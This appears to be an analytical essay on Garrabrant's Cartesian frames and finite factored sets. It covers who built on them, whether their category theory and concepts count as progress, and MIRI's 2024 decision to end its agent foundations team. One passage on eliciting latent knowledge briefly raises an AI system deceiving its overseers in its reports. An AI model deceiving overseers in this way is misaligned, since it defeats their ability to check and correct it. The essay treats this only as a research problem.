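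The most useful contribution of factored sets to decision theory is to trace the disagreement between the two schools to a missing detail, which is the more specific act we meant. Garrabrant thought both schools fill in this detail wrongly. His example is a prisoner's dilemma against someone with similar psychology. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some of your reasoning also happens in your opponent, and some is yours alone. Garrabrant thought the right specific act depends on how much of the decision is in each part, and that finding this out requires looking at how the agent thinks, but he gave no method for doing so.

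Readers questioned whether the definition could apply to real events. One gave the example of a snowstorm in Vermont the previous night. Almost everything that happened on Earth beforehand belongs to the storm's causal history, so a counterfactable version of it might have to specify nearly the whole state of the planet. Garrabrant replied that one could use a coarse W and condition on everything already known, which makes histories much smaller. He also suggested treating counterfactability as a matter of degree. These answers are sensible, but he didn't work out the idea of degrees in the post.

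Garrabrant ended by applying the idea to eliciting latent knowledge, the AI safety problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including things its overseers can't check. On his account, a good report screens off the process that produced it from everything the overseers care about. One reader objected that a full record of the system's computation would pass this test without telling anyone whether the system was deceiving them. Garrabrant agreed, and said that the overseers' understanding of the report has to do the screening off. That states the goal better, but the original difficulty of understanding the report remains.

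### Who put Cartesian frames to work

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, came closest to building on Cartesian frames. His own formalism, generalised models, describes a situation by its features, the combinations of values they can take, and the probabilities of those combinations. He showed that every Cartesian frame corresponds to generalised models in which an agent's option and an environment's option together leave exactly one world with nonzero probability. The maps between frames also carry over to generalised models.

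Many generalised models correspond to the same frame, because a frame has no probabilities to distinguish them. In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks about green or red while deciding whether to go for a walk in a place that may have bears. A coarser frame ignores the colour, and his translation preserves the coarsening. Armstrong's work was about frames, but he didn't use a theorem about them to settle a question about generalised models. The work mainly shows that his formalism was broad enough to include Garrabrant's.

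Ramana Kumar checked the mathematics closely and took on formalising the series in a proof assistant, software that verifies every step of a proof. He also found an error in Garrabrant's (2020) *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, which claimed that the sum of two agents, which can do anything either of them can do, controls only what one of them already controlled. Kumar gave a counterexample with two worlds. The claim can fail if, for example, one agent can make sure a door ends up open but not that it ends up shut, and the other can only make sure it ends up shut. Neither controls the door, but their sum does. Another exchange, under the post on the eight definitions, led to an exception for agents with no options. A different reader encoded an example in Avalog, an experimental theorem prover. This work made the theory more reliable but did not apply it to anything new.

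Andrew Critch's 2022 work on boundaries has more to do with embedded agents. To describe living things by what separates their insides from their surroundings, he divided the world into an environment, a boundary and an interior, with the inside and outside affecting each other only through the boundary. He compared this to a Cartesian frame extended over time with the agent split in two. The comparison helps readers who know frames, but his argument doesn't depend on it, and his definitions use things frames can't express, namely how probabilities pass from one moment to the next and how much information leaks across the boundary. Chris Lakin later compiled writing on boundaries and AI safety, but the compilation doesn't use either framework.

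*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, is the most telling case, because it uses causal graphs even though one of its authors, Kumar, knew Cartesian frames in detail. It treats agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and looks for them by changing the mechanisms in a causal graph and seeing which other mechanisms change in response. That requires interventions, which Pearl's theory had and neither of Garrabrant's frameworks did at the time.

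*Cartesian Frames* was meant to interest philosophers, and it suggests philosophical questions that the framework might help with. One is whether rational individuals can form irrational groups. Frames would let us treat a group as an agent with options of its own and judge it by the same standard as its members. Another is Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, which is whether the best act in a simplified description of a decision is still the best in a fuller one. The paper doesn't answer either question, and there seems to be little sign that decision theorists have taken them up.

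### The missing successor

Garrabrant planned to build a theory from factored sets that would replace Cartesian frames, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. He published parts of it, including the definition of observing, a definition of a subagent that he was uneasy about, and counterfactability. When he posted "Counterfactability", he said he was moving a batch of the previous year's ideas to LessWrong. Later that month he began a series on geometric rationality, a different subject that concerns averaging by multiplying instead of adding. The 2024 paper on factored space models is about random variables and independence.

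A successor would also have had to deal with uncertainty about mathematics, a problem that Garrabrant noticed early. Cartesian frames start from a set of possible worlds, most of which never happen. An agent that is part of the world has limited computing power, so it may not know whether some very large number is prime, and one of the two "worlds" it is considering is then a contradiction. Garrabrant called connecting frames to this kind of uncertainty a major open problem. Factored sets also start from a set of possibilities, so they have the same problem.

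### Recent work on agents and abstraction

The idea behind Cartesian frames, that the line around an agent depends on how we describe the world, has become more popular since 2020. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that any basic science of agency has to make agency relative to a frame, and discusses what this means for reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. It takes properties that earlier writers had proposed as essential to agency and shows that each depends on the frame. This resembles Garrabrant's objection to a fixed split between agent and environment, but the argument doesn't need his tables or his calculus of agents, so it supports his starting point more than his mathematics.

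On abstraction, Garrabrant had hoped that conditional orthogonality would help us say when a simple description is good enough. John Wentworth and David Lorell have worked on a closely related idea, natural latents, which they wrote up as a paper in 2025. They look for a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and that we could work out from any one part. They use ordinary probabilistic independence and track how small errors add up, while Garrabrant's orthogonality is exact. The recent papers on causal abstraction rely on Pearl's interventions. Researchers in both areas want variables that summarise other variables, which factored sets were supposed to be good at, but they have worked on the problem without factored sets.

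## Whether category theory and clearer concepts count as progress

Work that few people use can still be progress if it contains results that nobody could have reached by simpler means, or if it supplies concepts that researchers need before they can do anything else. Category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them, is the obvious place to look for such results, because other people had already built a large categorical theory that applies to Cartesian frames.

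### What Chu spaces supplied

Pratt's *Chu Spaces* (1999), notes for a summer school on category theory, represented orders, topological spaces and vector spaces as Chu spaces. Pratt also used Chu spaces to interpret the operations of linear logic, which restricts how often one may reuse an assumption. Garrabrant's ideas about agency came from other sources. In his October 2020 slides, *Cartesian Frames*, he named three "conceptual parents": Marcus Hutter's model of an agent exchanging signals with its environment, Pearl's causality, and game theory. He wrote in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) that this post and the next would mostly cover standard facts about Chu spaces, along with what they mean for agents.

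The most important of these facts concern maps between tables. The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* has a driver choosing a road, with numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before she discovers the country road, her table has only the first two rows. Call the small table C and the large one D. A map from C to D consists of a function g from the rows of C to the rows of D, and a function h from the columns of D back to the columns of C. They have to satisfy

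a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every row a of C and every column f of D,

where · and ⋆ are the rules for reading a cell in C and D. Here g sends each road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself, so both sides give the same number. No map goes from D to C, because it would have to send the country road to a row containing only 6s, and C has no such row.

Garrabrant reads a map from C to D as a sign that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. Every cell in row g(a) also appears in row a, so if a guarantees a property of the outcome, g(a) guarantees it too. The first driver can guarantee at least 5 by taking the highway. The second can do the same, and can also guarantee 6.

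An agent can also become stronger without gaining an option. If somebody promises the first driver that it won't rain, her table loses a column, and there is a map from the old table to the new one. Garrabrant noticed that calling both changes "stronger" conflates two ideas, and he gave an example in which they come apart. It works like a deal that needs both sides:

| | environment offers | environment declines |
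|---|---|---|
| agent offers | deal | no deal |
| agent declines | no deal | no deal |

A smaller table has "no deal" as its only cell. The larger table reduces to it if the environment promises to decline, which gives a map from large to small. The larger table also reduces to it if the agent commits to declining, which gives a map from small to large. Each agent is therefore "at least as strong" as the other, although only one of them can reach a deal. Garrabrant found this correction to a natural misreading by taking the mathematicians' definition of a map seriously.

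Swapping the rows and columns of a table is also useful because it turns every theorem about agents into a theorem about environments. Garrabrant's example of a sum of two agents is Rebecca, who can play chess or put her plate on the board and have lunch, so her environment has to be ready for either decision. If the chess table has three columns and the lunch table has two, the sum has six, one for each pair of responses. In the product of two agents, the environment determines which situation arises and the agent needs a plan for each. Garrabrant proved that the sum gives the weakest agent that is stronger than both, and swapping rows and columns gave him the matching theorem about products. He was less sure what the swap means philosophically. It exchanges the agent's choices with its uncertainty, and "possible" may not mean the same thing in the two cases.

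The theory of Chu spaces already had rules for these operations, but Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether there is a map from one table to another. He conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete, in which case probably no fast method works for all large tables.

### Whether any conclusion about agents needed the maps

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves the best-known theorem in the series, that no agent controls what it observes, using the rows and columns of one table and no maps. Garrabrant renamed Chu spaces partly because his interpretation draws attention to different mathematical questions, and observation is the clearest example.

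Subagents are a better case for category theory. Let ⊥ be the table with one row for each possible world and a single column, so its agent picks the world. A map from C to ⊥ amounts to choosing one column of C. The categorical definition makes C a subagent of D if every map from C to ⊥ can be split into a map from C to D followed by a map from D to ⊥. If C is a company's sales department and D is the whole company, any situation the department might face must come from fitting the department into the company and letting the company face one of its own situations.

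From this definition, *Cartesian Frames* proves in a few lines that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. If a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department, and the department is a subagent of the company, then every map from the assistant to ⊥ can go through the department. The part from the department to ⊥ can go through the company, so the assistant's map can too.

The paper gives an equivalent definition that doesn't mention maps between frames. It uses an extra table whose rows are the sales department's options, whose columns are what the rest of the company might do, and whose cells are the company's resulting acts. Feeding those acts into the company's own table gives the department's view of the world. We can prove the same result about the assistant by feeding one such table into another, with some care over duplicate rows. The main theorem also uses these more elementary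 definitions. It shows that we can reach any subagent in two steps, by having the larger agent give up some of its options and then treating what is left as a team that includes the subagent. The proof is short because it only requires deleting the larger agent's acts that never appear in the extra table.

None of the main conclusions about agents therefore seems to need category theory. It did provide a compact definition of a subagent, shorter proofs, and some independent support for choices that might otherwise look arbitrary. For example, Garrabrant treats two tables as the same if they match once duplicate rows and columns are removed, which makes sense because two acts with identical results are the same act for the agent. This coincides with homotopy equivalence, which is defined through maps.

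A map between two tables also remains a map when we replace each outcome with a description at another level, because the replacement changes both sides of the equation in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, an agent may ask for chocolate, and the environment has apples or oranges, with or without chocolate, which makes four columns. If we replace each snack with how much the agent enjoys it, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the apple and orange columns become duplicates and only two columns remain.

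In 2021, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild were still presenting the larger benefits of category theory as something to look for. They put the categorical details in an appendix and used tables in the main text, which suited an audience of philosophers. In their conclusion, they said it would be interesting to turn the categorical side into an independent foundation and see whether it streamlined proofs or helped solve problems in philosophy. They said much the same about the connection with linear logic.

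### Factored sets as combinatorics

Of the two frameworks, only Cartesian frames are category-theoretic. Finite factored sets belong to combinatorics, which deals largely with counting and arranging finite collections and is the field of Garrabrant's doctorate. Their definitions need only sets and partitions, and the proof of the 2021 theorem also uses polynomials.

The definitions do have a categorical flavour. Garrabrant told Filan that a partition presents a set as a disjoint union, while a factorization presents it as a product. In category theory, the disjoint union of two sets is their sum, and sums are dual to products, as they are for frames. This makes it natural to look for a version of the whole theory in those terms. The commenter Gurkenglas tried to find one, but the definition of history did not fit the pattern.

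History without evidence does fit another standard pattern, a correspondence between two ordered collections that category theorists call a Galois connection. For any set H of factors, the history of X lies inside H exactly when H settles X. The general theory of Galois connections then implies that the history of two questions taken together is the union of their histories, which Garrabrant could also prove directly.

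This pattern fails once we have evidence. Suppose the factors are three bits and we know that the second and third match. The history of the first bit is just that bit. If we add the second bit to the set, it still settles the first, but it no longer meets the condition about combining answers from two elements, because taking the first two bits from 000 and the third from 011 gives 001, where the second and third bits don't match. We could restore the pattern by allowing only sets that meet the condition, but that condition is the theory's main combinatorial idea, so the categorical version would tidy up the theory without replacing that idea.

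### How to tell whether a concept is progress

If the category theory wasn't essential, the case for the frameworks depends mostly on their concepts. People use four tests when they argue about this kind of research, and the tests don't all give the same result.

**Does it solve a problem that somebody had already named?** Mayer was advised to apply this test when he posted his proof for infinite sets. The test is hard to cheat because nobody can adjust the problem to suit the answer. The usual defence of new concepts is that they let people state problems they couldn't state before, and the 2021 paper relies on this. For example, economists who study group decisions ask whether individual preferences can combine into a sensible group preference over the same alternatives. Once a frame treats the group as an agent with its own options, one can also ask how much a few members with different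 aims would reduce what the group can do, or which members it is most important to keep aligned with the group. These are good questions, but a sceptic can fairly reply that listing questions is much easier than answering one.

Garrabrant did name a problem of his own for frames. Game theorists can flatten a game such as chess, in which players move in order and learn things along the way, into a table whose rows and columns are complete strategies. Garrabrant wanted to know when one can recover the order of play, and who knew what, from the table alone with its labels removed. Frames recover part of this, because one can read off what an agent can observe, but the result was disappointing because he came to think that they mostly failed to capture time. Factored sets do better here, because Mayer confirmed Garrabrant's conjecture about infinite sets, though a sceptic will point out that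 the conjecture existed only because of the theory.

**Do independent people reuse it?** Someone who didn't invent a concept has little reason to adopt it unless it saves them work. Chu spaces pass this test, since mathematicians used them in logic and in models of computation long before Garrabrant applied them to agents. That counts in favour of the tables, though it doesn't show that interpreting them as descriptions of agents is right. The test is imperfect because reuse also depends on habit, the size of the field and whether anyone has written a good introduction, so a correct concept can go unused for decades.

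Secrecy can also delay reuse, but it can't explain the lack of uptake here, because Garrabrant published both frameworks openly and gave talks on them. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that he thought this slowed it down significantly, contrary to some views at MIRI.

One test of whether a clearer concept counts as progress is whether it changes what anyone expects to see. The test is meant to catch cases where a reader feels less confused but is no better at telling true claims from false ones. Defenders reply that definitions aren't predictions, and that a forecast wouldn't have helped the ten-year-old in Soares's example understand infinity.

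Factored sets can make predictions about data not yet collected. If X is before Y, everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Suppose a researcher has inferred from two variables that X comes first, then finds a third that helps to predict X but not Y. Unless that is a coincidence, the inferred order was wrong. Testing this needs no algorithm for searching through factored sets, but nobody seems to have reported trying it. A Cartesian frame makes no comparable prediction, because it describes what an agent could do but not what it will do.

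Mathematicians tend to trust an idea when different definitions lead to it. Subagents have several equivalent definitions, and the theory of factored sets carried over intact when it was translated into random variables. This evidence is available before anyone has applied the work, which is probably why Garrabrant relied on it.

Proving that definitions agree is also the easiest test for a mathematician to pass, since it is ordinary mathematical work. Restating a theory is more informative when part of the theory is lost. Orthogonality kept its content through every version, while the claim about time has needed more and more qualification, and Garrabrant's definition of agency as time travel did not carry over to factored sets.

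A defender and a sceptic could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether it counts as progress. The defender gives most weight to restatement because it is the only one of the four that can provide evidence in a theory's first years. The sceptic looks first at the other three, which is becoming more reasonable now that the work is five or six years old.

### MIRI's judgement

Organisations that pay for research have to decide without waiting for this argument to end. The most relevant decision came from Garrabrant's own employer.

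In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), chief executive Malo Bourgon described how MIRI's priorities had changed. Agent foundations became its main focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a different, more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". His judgment did not cover Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant had begun posting about two months earlier. In 2021 and 2022, when factored sets were new, MIRI gave agent foundations smaller-scale support while it looked for a better plan.

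Bourgon announced in January 2024 that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. He said the change was mainly because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings than MIRI expected, and because MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. He wrote that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what the problem required. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years.

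One staff member dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did better than others. The dissenter wanted more of it to support regulation, for instance by using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the new priorities and said MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes.

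That support soon ended for Garrabrant's team. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the agent foundations researchers, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with separate funding, but decided to part ways.

One reader commenting on the newsletter on LessWrong asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would drop the kind of work that a pause is supposed to make time for. A commenter from MIRI answered that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the commenter still thought the world was better off for having it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but came to think the team would be healthier on its own than inside an organisation with little hope for its work.

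The strategy update doesn't discuss Cartesian frames or factored sets. MIRI's leaders judged a whole research area by whether it would help soon enough, and they could have reached the same decision even if they thought every theorem correct and interesting. They were also pessimistic about nearly all technical work on alignment, so their decision doesn't show that they thought factored sets less promising than, say, interpretability.

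MIRI's decision not to keep the team is still evidence against one claim supporters would like to make, that clearer concepts will eventually reach the people who build AI systems. MIRI had argued this in 2018. Its leaders knew the work and the people doing it, and had every reason to hope it would succeed. If they had seen the frameworks turning into something engineers could use within a few years, keeping the team would have been the obvious choice.

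### Funding since the team left

Demski wrote in August 2024 that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured funding. He set up a Patreon page so that people could fund him directly. He planned to continue roughly the same work, since several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to. This included studying when an agent can trust a modified version of itself, and further deconfusion. He thought confusion about concepts such as human values was still what held AI safety back.

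Some former MIRI researchers hoped to find a shared home. According to a comment under the June newsletter, the new Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied on behalf of several of them to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funds work on existential risk. AFFINE received relatively small amounts, and individual applications still looked like the most likely route to funding. The comment doesn't include the fund's reasons. Another commenter described the group as having no agreed leadership or agenda, and a funder might turn down such a group without having any view about orthogonality.

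Money and affiliation are also weak evidence of the quality of the mathematics. The largest paper on factored sets, which restates them with random variables, appeared in December 2024, about five months after the team left MIRI.

A MIRI employee gave a more favourable verdict in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. A reader had asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over similar organisations, and the employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said that the team had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI more broadly, and labelled this a personal opinion.

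The remark covers all the team's work, including logical induction and the essays on embedded agency, which reached many more readers than factored sets. Applying it to these two frameworks would require examples of discussions of agency that rely on them, and neither *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* nor *Discovering Agents* relies on either framework.
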